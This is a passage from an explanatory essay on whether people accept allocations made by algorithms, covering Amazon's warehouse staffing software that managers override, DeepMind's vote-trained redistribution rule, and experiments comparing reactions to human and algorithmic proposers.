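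The new policy's effect on segregation is also uncertain. Early in the project, the Stanford team simulated automatic assignment to a neighbourhood school with the option to apply elsewhere, which resembles Option B. This produced much the same results as the lottery and did not improve diversity, so the team dropped it. Option C restricts choice more, and its effect will depend on the boundaries and on where the district puts its language programs.

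As in 2020, the district is asking for approval of a principle before families can see a map. The plan will probably face its hardest test when parents learn which school is theirs, since Boston's protests began only once families saw their own school's new hours. San Francisco at least plans to publish the details before the final vote and to leave more than a year before the first children are affected. Even so, where few local parents would choose the nearby school, a guaranteed seat there may feel more like losing the chance to go elsewhere than gaining a right.

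## Amazon's warehouse staffing software: managers who override it

Managers in Amazon warehouses can often ignore staffing software they disagree with, whereas a San Francisco family that refuses its school place has to find another school. In June and July 2026, Business Insider reported from internal documents and Slack messages that Amazon was testing programs that work out where warehouse employees should be, and that some managers kept overriding them. Amazon is the coordinator here, and it needs these managers, who are its own employees, to carry out the plans they are rejecting.

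### What the software calculates

Full Facility Load Balancing moves people between jobs within a warehouse. It forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends transfers, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a summary of the June report. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the July report, a second program, DOPLERS, works out staffing plans, and a third, Right Link Station, automatically records when people in support roles sign in.

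The gain comes from moving spare workers to areas that are short of them. Suppose each worker can handle 100 packages an hour, and 1,000 packages will reach each of two areas in the next hour. Area A has 12 workers, two more than it needs, while area B has 8 and will fall 200 packages behind. If two workers move from A to B, both areas finish on time and nobody works longer.

Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon's documents estimate the software could save nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 for each hour saved, so the projected saving is probably almost all pay for hours Amazon would no longer need. At 2,000 hours a year per person, the hours saved equal the work of about 3,500 full-time employees. Amazon disputes the figures and says they come from hypothetical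 models, not real productivity.

The pilot focuses on loading packages into outgoing carts. Amazon aimed to expand it in 2026 to all its North American fulfilment centres that use robots.

### How managers got round it

Some managers ignored the recommendations and kept more people in their areas than the software advised. According to IT之家, Amazon acknowledged in an internal document that some warehouses had too many staff, edited time records to hide hours, or used loopholes to get around the rules. Other managers repeatedly asked for a way to turn off the automatic controls, or wanted their site heads to be able to do so. Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager demanded an immediate shutdown and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement.

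A manager who openly keeps two extra people is using authority that Amazon left in place. A manager who edits time records is misreporting, which hides the refusal from anyone who might correct it. Both are easier than quitting, because the manager keeps the job, the pay and the staff. This means that d, in the first section's condition for complying, is high unless Amazon adds a penalty.

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the story was wrong. Its spokesperson said the company was testing the tools at a small number of US warehouses, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software only gave them better information. According to Amazon, the documents recorded isolated observations from an early stage of the pilot, and the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. The Slack channel included only a few managers, and Amazon had set it up to collect feedback.

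The messages can't show that most managers resisted, because a feedback channel attracts complaints and no one has published how many recommendations managers overrode. But Amazon took the overrides seriously enough to make reducing them one of its measures of success for 2026.

### Protecting staff or correcting mistakes?

Managers may have wanted to protect their own areas. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that they distrusted recommendations particularly when having too few employees might threaten their area's productivity. In the example, the manager of area A could have good reason to refuse even if the forecast is the best available. Suppose there is a one in four chance that 1,200 packages reach A instead of 1,000. If two workers have left, A would then fall 200 packages behind, so its expected backlog is 50. Moving the workers still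 helps the warehouse, whose total expected backlog falls from 200 packages to 50. But A's expected backlog rises from zero to 50, so a manager who answers only for A would keep the two workers.

Amazon judges that manager by their own area's results, which is reason enough to override the software even if the manager doesn't feel entitled to any worker. It is unclear how heavily Amazon weighs those results. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) notes that it is hard to get managers to trust the software's decisions while holding them accountable for the outcome. The newsletter also suggests that managers may see the software as a threat to their jobs, but offers no evidence for this.

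The hidden hours are the best evidence that managers were protecting staff. A manager who thought a recommendation was wrong could keep the extra people openly and explain why. Hiding the hours makes more sense for a manager who expects the explanation to be rejected. But Amazon had begun to track overrides more closely, and if it counted every override against managers, even a manager with a good explanation might have hidden the hours.

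The other explanation is that managers knew things the software didn't. Many of their complaints were specific enough for an engineer to check. According to IT之家, managers reported that the software:

- recommended cuts after a brief drop in package volume
- pulled people away from urgent work
- prevented managers from reassigning idle employees
- left workers temporarily unable to take new tasks while different systems synchronised
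- caused packages to circulate through the warehouse repeatedly instead of going through the first time.

The complaint about idle employees is hard to explain as hoarding, because those managers wanted to move people and couldn't.

The first complaint is statistically plausible. If packages arrive at random, averaging 1,000 an hour, about 50 arrive every three minutes, and the typical variation is the square root of 50, about 7 packages or 14 percent. If a program relied only on the latest count, its staffing recommendations would often be off by one worker in ten. Over 15 minutes, the typical variation falls to about 6 percent. Full Facility Load Balancing also uses forecasts, which should smooth out some of the noise, but frequent updates make it easier to mistake a short lull for a lasting one.

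One manager asked whether the software took into account that Henry, who is 6 foot 3 and weighs 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under 5 feet tall and under 100 pounds. If the program counts each of them as one worker, it misses a difference that may matter a good deal to the work. But a manager who just wanted to keep Henry would also raise this objection. And Amazon may have good reason to leave such information out, since US law restricts discrimination against workers aged 40 and over.

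The technical faults probably explain most of the requests to switch the software off, while managers' efforts to protect their area's results better explain the hidden hours. No manager claimed in the reported messages that their staff belonged to them, but they may have felt entitled to make the staffing decisions. Warehouse supervisors had long used experience and local knowledge to balance staffing, and some now wanted site leaders to control the off switch. A manager could resent losing that authority even if they considered the software accurate.

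Amazon could learn more about why managers override the software by looking at what they do when it sends them extra people. Those who distrust its calculations should object to some of these transfers too, while those who mainly want to protect their own areas should welcome nearly all of them.

Employees cannot override the software when it moves them. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) drew on two years of ethnographic research in Amazon fulfilment centres and noted how little researchers know about algorithmic management outside gig work. Extra staff may give workers slack during a shift, and Shopifreaks expects constant rebalancing to remove it. A manager who keeps two spare people could therefore be protecting something workers value, whatever the manager's motive. Workers might equally be glad when the software sends help to an overloaded area.

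### Why overridden advice is hard to judge

Amazon wrote in one document that it could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers were required to follow its recommendations. If the software recommends ten people, but the manager keeps twelve and every package leaves on time, Amazon can't observe whether ten would have been enough.

Managers are more likely to follow recommendations they already agree with, so the success rate of those recommendations is a poor guide to how well the overridden ones would have worked. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, and managers follow 600, of which 540 work well, and override the other 400. Based only on the recommendations that were followed, the software looks 90 percent accurate. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 54 percent, if all the overridden recommendations would have failed, to 94 percent, if all of them would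 have worked.

Amazon's statement is a little too strong, since an override leaves some evidence. If two of the twelve people stood idle for the whole hour, ten would probably have been enough. If all twelve were busy and still fell behind, ten would almost certainly have been too few. If the twelve finished on time, it is unclear whether ten would have been enough, because the twelve may have slowed down to fill the hour.

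Amazon could estimate the software's accuracy by enforcing only 40 of the 400 disputed recommendations, chosen at random. If 10 of the 40 worked, the best estimate would be that 100 of the 400 would have worked, which would put the software's overall accuracy at 64 percent. If 30 worked, the estimate would be 84 percent. Managers who resented the test might let the recommendations fail, so the result would partly reflect their cooperation. But Amazon would have much better grounds for deciding whether to trust the software or the managers.

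If Amazon can't measure how accurate the recommendations are, it can't yet know whether the managers' changes made staffing worse. It therefore has less support for its claim that manual changes and old habits weaken even the best scientific models unless the system enforces limits. Some of the changes probably did make staffing worse, and others probably prevented delays.

### From advice to enforcement

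Amazon has moved from advice towards automatic decisions before. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* says the company first showed its vendor managers predictions of how many units to stock in each region. In 2015 it renamed the project "Hands off the Wheel" and began letting the system act automatically. Senior executives then set high targets for the share of the system's decisions that employees should leave unchanged.

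The closest precedent in a warehouse is AutoFlow, a staffing program whose recommendations changed every 15 minutes. According to BloombergQuint, an early version proposed putting half an employee at one station and half at another. In spring 2019, executives told managers at Amazon's BFI4 warehouse to rely on the program and mostly leave it alone, though they could override it if something went wrong. Shobe, who ran the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall" and learn from it.

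AutoFlow at first overreacted to modest shifts in demand and later improved. When managers don't override a program, engineers can see its mistakes and fix them. But Shobe believed the shipping team would have done better than the software in the meantime, and found this hard to accept. The warehouse had to deal with the delays, and the benefit came in later versions of the program.

Amazon's public descriptions of its newer tools vary. Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (October 2025) presents Project Eluna as an AI system that helps operators make better-informed decisions. Kamnani's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* describes a labour-planning platform for more than 100 North American sort centres that is moving the organisation towards fully autonomous, "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

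Amazon wrote in its planning document for the staffing programs, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." This doesn't necessarily contradict the spokesperson's assurance that managers still decide, since the spokesperson was describing the pilot. But a manager who has read the plan has little reason to expect the current arrangement to last. The roadmap includes a halfway stage that limits how far managers can depart from a recommendation. With a limit of two, for instance, a manager advised to use ten people could keep twelve but not fifteen.

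Enforcing the software's allocations could remove a reason for managers to keep spare workers, which advice alone can't do. In the example, A's manager hesitates to release two workers because they may not come back. If the software detected a surge within three minutes and returned them immediately, A would fall only about 10 packages behind instead of 200. But A's manager can rely on this only if B's manager has to give the workers up again. When everyone can refuse, each manager has a reason to keep spare people because the others do. Enforcement would still depend on the software detecting the surge and workers being able to accept new tasks straight away, which managers said was not always the case.

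Enforcement makes open refusal harder but leaves the reason to refuse in place, so some managers may turn to methods that Amazon can't easily see, such as editing time records, which they already know how to do. If the software estimates how fast people work from those records, hidden hours would also make its recommendations worse. Suppose twelve people handle 1,200 packages in an hour, but the manager records two of them under another area. According to the records, ten people handled 120 packages each. The next time 1,200 packages are due, the software recommends ten people when the area needs twelve, which gives the manager even more reason to hide two workers' hours.

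Automatic sign-in records for support staff, like those from Right Link Station, might close one such loophole. Managers could still exaggerate how urgent their work is, or let a task take longer so that their area appears to need all its staff. They could also follow a bad recommendation exactly and let packages pile up. This would be shading in Hart and Moore's sense, and Amazon would find it hard to punish managers for doing what the software recommended.

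The target of fewer manual interventions has a similar weakness, because the count would fall if the software improved but also if managers gave up reporting its mistakes or hid more hours. To know which had happened, Amazon would need to compare the count with late packages, idle time and repeated handling. Strict enforcement would also remove a source of corrections, since a manager noticed the packages going round in circles and asked for a shutdown until engineers fixed the problem.

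In August 2026, BGR reported that Amazon still planned stricter controls and that it was unclear whether the system would work better without managers overriding it. There appear to be no published results yet from warehouses where Amazon enforced the recommendations.

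## Sharing rules that an AI learned from people's votes

Amazon designed its staffing software to save hours and then had to persuade managers to follow it, whereas researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind tried making acceptance the goal from the start. They trained an AI to invent a rule for sharing money and scored the AI by how many votes its rule would win. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) reported in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* that the rule won more votes overall than three well-known principles of fair division and than human referees. Work since 2022 has turned to other goals and to language models, but this experiment is still useful because people voted on the principle of division.

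### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds online. At the start of each round they receive coins and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a "referee" divides it among the players. One player, the head player, receives 10 coins at the start of each round. The other three, the tail players, receive the same amount as each other, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

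The total is largest when everyone contributes everything, because each coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins. Koster and colleagues compared three ways to divide the fund:

- The egalitarian rule gives everyone the same amount.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player put in. It holds people responsible for their choices but not for their starting advantages.

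Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each tail player puts in all 4 of theirs. The fund is then 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule divides it in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player put in. These fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5, so the head player gets a seventh of the fund.

| Rule | Paid to head player | Paid to each tail player | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
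|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 6.80 | 6.80 | 11.80 | 6.80 |
| Libertarian | 8.00 | 6.40 | 13.00 | 6.40 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.89 | 7.77 | 8.89 | 7.77 |

Under the egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so players earn more by keeping their coins and sharing in what others contribute. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in this example ends up with less than the 10 coins they could have kept. Contributing all 10 would not help, because everyone would then receive 8.80.

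In the first experiment, with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players learned to contribute more, but head players did not, and head players gave less when the tail players were poorer.

Most voters preferred the rule that the AI found to the libertarian rule, even though the libertarian rule seems strong by the standards of the earlier cases. The libertarian rule respects each player's claim to what they put in, leaves nobody worse off than if they had kept their coins, and gives everyone a reason to contribute everything.

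### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues could not ask people to vote millions of times, so they trained the AI mostly on simulated players:

1. They collected about 4,000 sets of data from people playing earlier versions of the game.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people, predicting how much each would contribute next.
3. They used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, to adjust the AI's rule so that it won more of the simulated players' votes.
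4. They tested the rule on new people and used the results to improve the simulation.

In earlier trials, the best predictor of a person's vote had been how much a rule paid them relative to their starting coins. The chance that a simulated player voted for rule A over rule B was therefore

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (a − b)))

Here a and b are the player's total payments under each rule, divided by the coins they received per round. Suppose rule A pays a player 8 coins more than rule B over the whole game. For a tail player with 4 coins a round, a − b is 2 and the chance is 94 percent. For a head player with 10 coins a round, a − b is 0.8 and the chance is 75 percent.

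An AI trained to win votes can therefore gain by favouring the tail players, who are also more numerous. But if it takes too much from the head player, that player stops contributing and the fund shrinks. After about five million practice games, the AI had learned a compromise that pays people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, like the liberal egalitarian rule, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. If the head player in the example had put in only 2 coins, the liberal egalitarian rule would have paid them 1.4 and the AI's rule almost nothing.

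### How people voted

Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, in random order, then voted on which rule to use for a final four rounds. A rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian rule | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
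| Liberal egalitarian rule | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 players took part | 62.4% |

The AI's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and smallest when players started with the most unequal amounts. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues report that the AI won 64.5 percent of votes when everyone started with 10 coins but only 43.5 percent when the tail players started with 2. When they combined the two most unequal conditions, they found no reliable difference between the rules.

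Redistribution also can't fully explain why the AI beat the libertarian rule, because the AI won about 60 percent of those votes even when everyone started with the same amount. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, suggests that the AI overpaid people for contributing, presumably so that they learned faster that contributing was worthwhile.

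Koster and colleagues trained the fourth rival in the same way, but on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. Its rule paid mainly the tail players. Real head players, who started with more money, quickly stopped contributing, and groups earned less overall than under the other AI's rule, so the tail players suffered too. When all players started with equal money, the two rules were about equally popular.

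Another AI, the "AI Economist", was trained entirely on simulated workers and traders and had a similar problem. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, it proposed tax rates above 50 percent at every income level and up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes. They doubt that such a plan would be politically acceptable.

The human referees were 61 former players, who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 per vote. In their games, the players started with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The referees were less willing than the AI to pay the head player little, and they gave the tail players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. Perhaps they felt the head player was entitled to a larger share. But they also responded less than the AI to everyone's contributions, and they had only a few practice games to learn from. The players didn't know which referee was the AI, and Koster and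 colleagues concede that some might have preferred a person if they had known.

### Claims to money that nobody earned

The experiment provides little evidence about how people defend something they have worked for or planned their lives around, because the computer chose the head player at random and the session lasted half an hour at most. A low payment might have disappointed a head player without making them feel robbed.

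The most obvious entitlement, players' own coins, was also protected. The referee divided only the common fund, so a head player could keep all 10 of their coins in any round by contributing nothing. Boston's families had no comparable way to keep their old school hours when the new timetable came out.

The game may also have led players to feel entitled to an equal share. In the first ten rounds, which had no referee, everyone received the same amount from the fund. In later rounds, the screen showed each player's equal share first and then the referee's changes. In the example above, players would see the liberal egalitarian rule cut the head player's payment from 6.80 to 3.89, and the libertarian rule cut each tail player's from 6.80 to 6.40. Koster and colleagues ran extra sessions in which people also played under the libertarian rule before meeting the referees. Players still preferred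 the AI's rule, so the equal split at the start probably doesn't explain its success.

Starting money seemed to affect what people expected. A player's payment relative to their own starting coins was the only measure that predicted votes in all four contests between computer-run rules. This could mean that head players felt owed more, or that a few extra coins matter less to someone who already has 10.

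A better test would have some head players earn their coins through work before the vote. The outcome is hard to predict, because people who earned their role in the ultimatum game didn't reliably keep more for themselves. If players who had earned their money resisted redistribution much more strongly, the AI would have to learn a different rule to win the vote.

### What a majority can hide

There are three tail players for every head player, so a rule can win 75 percent of the votes even if every head player opposes it. When the starting coins were 10, 4, 4 and 4, the AI's rule won 96 of 144 votes against the libertarian rule. That total could come from two thirds of each group, or from 89 percent of the tail players and none of the head players.

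The first section's scheme, in which nine people gain at a tenth person's expense, would probably win by nine votes to one, so an AI trained to win votes would have no reason to avoid it. In the investment game, what protected head players was mainly that they held much of the money. They had 10 of the 22 coins in a 10-4-4-4 group, so the majority needed them to contribute. The other families in a school district don't depend in this way on a family whose child has to start school at 7:15, and an AI that learned from votes could sacrifice that family's interests at no loss to the rest.

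Koster and colleagues recognise the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the AI's training goal, but don't say which protections or how strong. One option would be to require individual rationality, which would rule out the nine-to-one scheme.

Votes are also a poor measure of legitimacy. When Koster and colleagues asked players about the two referees, the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they said would make them better off. Fairness mattered too, but much less. A player who votes for the rule that pays them more hasn't shown that they would accept it if it paid them less.

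Tacchetti and colleagues add that designers have to decide whose votes count, and that people who know an AI is learning from their behaviour may try to influence the result. They describe a later method, HCMD-zero, that starts with a random rule, asks people to vote between two games played under it, and trains the next version on their votes. After about seven rounds, the AI's rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. Researchers no longer need to choose the rival rules, but the method still learns only from votes.

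### From votes to total earnings

In a successor to the investment game, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues instead trained the AI to maximise the total amount that players took home from a shared resource (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2025). The research had 4,952 participants in total.

The resource starts at 200 units. In each round, the AI offers part of it to each of four players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent. The resource can last indefinitely if everyone keeps about 29 percent, since the 71 percent they return grows back to roughly the original amount. But each player can earn more in the short run by keeping everything.

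When a simple program offered everyone equal amounts, all four players were still active at the end in only 5 percent of games. When it made offers in proportion to what each player had last returned, at least one player lasted to the end in 60 percent of games, but all four never lasted. Under this rule, a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on. When the AI made the offers, at least one player lasted to the end in 65 percent of games, and all four did in just over half of those. Players also took home far more in total.

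The AI typically cut off people who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the resource was plentiful. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues turned this second pattern into a simple rule that they could explain to players. With R units available, the rule divides a fraction (R/200)²² equally and the rest in proportion to what people last returned. The fraction divided equally is about 32 percent at 190 units and almost nothing at 150.

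A retrained version of the AI earned players more than this simple rule, yet players who had the simple rule rated it as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. Entitlement may have had little to do with this apparent preference for a less efficient scheme. The simple rule shared the proceeds more equally, and its players were told how it worked, while players under the AI were told only its goal. The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the rule.

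### Whether anyone could refuse

In both DeepMind games, players could keep their coins instead of contributing, but they couldn't leave for another group or a different referee. The 2022 players could vote on the final rounds. In the 2025 experiments, players rated the AI but couldn't vote on whether to keep it, and it could shut them out for several rounds. People who dislike a scheme but have no alternative may cooperate anyway, so high contributions under the AI don't show that players would have chosen it.

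Later work on AI-managed resources often has no human participants. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks, in which each player belongs to several overlapping groups. Its simulations can show whether a rule would sustain cooperation, but they can't show whether people would feel cheated by it.

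*CoopEval* (2026) gives players a real option to refuse, although the players are language models. Each model proposes a mediator, a fixed plan that determines the move of any player who delegates to it. The models choose one mediator by approval voting, and each then decides whether to delegate to it or act alone.

Such a plan can make cooperation safe without forcing anyone to join. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player earns 3 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner acts alone, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.

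*Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that language models agreed on among themselves with rules that an outside program found by trial and error. In a game much like the investment game, the outside program produced a rule to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. One self-governing group required its members to contribute at least 1 percent of their wealth. No overseer enforced these rules, so the models could ignore them. Groups were reluctant to adopt penalties for their own members, much as the human referees were reluctant to give head players low payments. But the human players preferred the stricter AI, so leniency doesn't necessarily make a rule more popular.

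Language models can also help people find an agreement instead of imposing one. The Habermas Machine, another DeepMind system, drafts statements that a group with opposing views might endorse, then revises them in response to criticism. In a 2023 test with 5,734 UK residents, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Opinions tended to move towards the majority's position. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. A minority can therefore be well represented in the text and still change its opinions more than the majority does. The minority had less at stake than the head players, though, because the statements didn't take anything from anyone.

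In Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), people in a dispute had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the human mediators at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that it helped people find mutually beneficial solutions was weaker. An AI that proposes trades may face less resistance than one that assigns shares, because each side can ask for something in return for what it gives up.

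The registered experiment *Endogenous AI-tocracy* comes closer to letting people reject the AI itself. Before playing a game about contributing to a common fund, participants vote on whether an AI should score their behaviour. The computer then picks one person's vote at random and applies it to the whole group, so someone who votes against the AI may still have to play under it. Comparing these people with those who voted for the AI could show whether being overruled makes people contribute less.

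## Does it matter that an algorithm proposes it?

Players in DeepMind's investment game preferred an AI referee to human ones, but they didn't know which was which. Boston parents knew a computer had produced their children's new school hours, and some of them protested against algorithms as well as early start times. People who reject a scheme like Boston's may dislike the allocation itself or the fact that an algorithm proposed it.

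To distinguish a general dislike of algorithms from a stronger objection to unfair splits when an algorithm proposes them, an experiment has to vary both the proposer and the fairness of the split. Suppose 90 percent of people accept a fair split from a person and 50 percent accept an unfair one. If 80 percent accept a fair split from an algorithm and 40 percent accept an unfair one, people like the algorithm less, but unfairness lowers acceptance by 40 points in both cases. If only 20 percent accepted the algorithm's unfair split, the drop would be 60 points, and people would be objecting more to unfairness when an algorithm proposed it.

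### The alternative people have in mind

*Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) surveyed 4,378 American parents about a school district that had too few tutors for the students who needed them. The district was considering an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared the algorithm with one of four methods the district might already be using and said which was fairer.

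| Current method | Parents who thought the algorithm was fairer |
|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% |
| Simple rule | 61% |
| Requests from parents | 56% |
| School counsellor's judgement | 54% |

The algorithm was the same every time, so the 27-point range comes from the alternatives. Parents disliked the lottery mainly because it might give a tutor to a student who didn't need one.

Views also differed widely by education and politics. Seventy percent of parents with a college degree thought the algorithm fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. The figures were 62 percent for liberals and 32 percent for conservatives. Johnson and Zhang had expected less advantaged parents to distrust a system based on requests, since schools tend to respond more to advantaged families, but these parents were more likely than advantaged parents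 to favour it.

Parents then read that the algorithm had no grades from other districts, so it never recommended a tutor for children who moved often, many of whom came from poorer families. Most of the parents who had considered the algorithm fairer now opposed using it, and opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education. These parents had the most reason to worry that their children would lose out, which suggests they objected to the allocation more than to the use of an algorithm.

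Self-interest also affects whether people want a human to decide. In a 2022 series of online experiments, 119 people imagined applying for a job. They thought an AI would be more impartial than a human resources manager, yet 77 percent preferred the manager. On average, participants thought the manager gave them a better chance. One said that a machine wouldn't take their charm into account.

In the next experiment, 369 people learned that the human decider was biased. When the bias favoured them, 63 percent chose the human over an impartial AI, but only 19 percent did when it went against them. When they didn't know whom the bias favoured, 37 percent chose the human. In a third experiment, people imagined that others in their profession looked down on them, and 59 percent still wanted a human interviewer. Knowing about human bias therefore doesn't always reverse the preference for humans.

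A person who benefits from a custom has a similar reason to prefer a human who will uphold it. A frequent flyer might call a program that sets the boarding order cold and mechanical, but be just as unhappy with a gate agent who applied the same order. So complaints about an algorithm are poor evidence, on their own, that people object to the use of an algorithm.

### Choosing a decider and judging the decision

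People can prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker in advance and still like its decisions less. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, found this in an experiment with 212 participants, nearly all students, who played for real money. They earned tokens from a coin toss (luck), a counting task (effort) and an intelligence-test puzzle (talent). A human or an algorithm then decided whether to redistribute the tokens within each pair of players.

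Both players said whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to decide, and if they disagreed, one of the two was picked at random. The human was an outsider who was paid a fixed fee and told to decide fairly. The algorithm was based on the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey. For instance, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76 percent of those people had left the tokens as they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 percent.

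Participants chose the algorithm about 64 percent of the time. Fear of human bias doesn't seem to explain this. Some participants learned which of two paintings the human decider preferred, and people can favour others who share even such a trivial preference. Learning this hardly changed participants' choices, perhaps because possible favouritism worried them less than a known bias worried people in the other experiment.

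Participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than algorithmic ones for both fairness and satisfaction, on seven-point scales and after accounting for the outcome. Other factors had larger effects on the fairness rating, which fell by 0.9 points when participants lost tokens overall and by 1.4 when the decision followed no consistent principle.

It would be inconsistent, for example, to split the tokens someone had earned through effort but let the winner of the coin toss keep theirs, since few people think luck deserves a reward and work doesn't. The algorithm dealt with each kind of token separately, so 13 percent of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 3 percent of the humans'. Participants disliked inconsistent decisions about equally whether a human or the algorithm made them, but they tolerated decisions based on a principle they didn't share. Similarly,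 parents at Boston's Henderson School couldn't see why a plan to let teenagers sleep later would move a high school's start time to 7:15.

People don't always accept a division as fair, even when the method behind it has been mathematically proved fair. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied reactions to such methods. About a third of participants considered the results less than fair, often because the method's assumptions left out other ideas of fairness or the way people behave in groups.

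Chugunova and Luhan's experiment also included something close to an entitlement, since participants had worked for some of their tokens. Those who had earned more than their partner were more likely to choose a human decider, by roughly 8 percentage points if they were ahead through effort and 11 if through talent, but being ahead through luck had no such effect. They may have trusted a person to respect what they had earned, but the human deciders shared tokens equally more often than the algorithm did.

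### Whether an algorithm makes a violation worse

Chugunova and Luhan found weak evidence that people minded losing tokens less when an algorithm took them than when a human did, the opposite of what we would expect if an algorithm made violations worse. Participants who didn't lose tokens were about 0.37 points more satisfied when a human had decided, but those who did were about equally satisfied either way. This difference between the groups was a quarter as large in a larger analysis that included people who couldn't choose whether a human or an algorithm decided.

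A German survey experiment with 1,602 respondents varied whether people or an automated system allocated COVID-19 vaccines, and whether teachers or prisoners got priority. Respondents' preference for one group over the other affected how legitimate they found the allocation, and the effect did not depend on whether people or the system had decided.

Rocking Robots describes an experiment by Claure and Jung in which two people shared a game of Tetris. An allocator gave a player 90, 50 or 10 percent of the turns. Players with few turns were well aware of the inequality, but they felt much the same about it whether they believed the allocator was human or AI.

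Some evidence points the other way. For *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom about a game in which one player splits £10 and the other has no say. The first player either chose the split or left the choice to a language model. Participants rated the social appropriateness of each of the 11 possible splits from −1 to 1, and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer. They rated eight of the splits as less appropriate when the language model chose them than when the player did. The gap was larger on average for splits that favoured the first player than for those that favoured the other.

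However, the gap did not grow steadily with unfairness. It was 0.10 when the recipient got nothing, 0.21 when they got £4 and 0.20 when they got half. An equal split violates nobody's claim, so participants were probably objecting to the delegation itself. The gap may be smaller for giving nothing only because people already rated this so low that ratings had little room to fall.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They considered it about equally appropriate to reject an unfair offer from a person and from a language model. They considered it somewhat more appropriate to reject a generous offer if it came from a language model. If algorithms made violations seem worse, the difference should have appeared for the unfair offers instead.

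This evidence mostly suggests that people dislike an unfair allocation about as much when a person proposes it as when an algorithm does, and that their dislike of the algorithm itself is smaller and less consistent. But nobody in these studies lost something they had held for years, so a family that has arranged its life around an 8:30 school start may react differently.

### Turning down money

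Ratings can't show whether people would actually refuse, but the ultimatum game can, because rejecting an offer costs the responder money. Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* describes a University College Dublin study in which the split was 90 cents for the proposer and 10 for the participant. According to TechRound, 49.2 percent of participants accepted when they thought the offer came from an AI, compared with 37.5 percent when they thought it came from a person.

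In the first section's condition for complying, v is 10 cents and d is zero. Someone who feels owed half the dollar refuses if 10 − 40λ is below zero, which means λ is above 0.25. If all participants felt owed half, 63 percent had a λ above 0.25 when facing a person and 51 percent when facing an AI. Alternatively, people may have felt owed less by a machine. The researchers suggest that people expect reciprocity and emotional fairness from other humans.

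Other experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found that people generally didn't treat human and algorithmic opponents differently, and that explaining the algorithm made no difference. But Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that participants in a repeated ultimatum game rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. They also rejected advantageous offers from the AI less often, which suggests that they cared more about their own earnings when playing against it.

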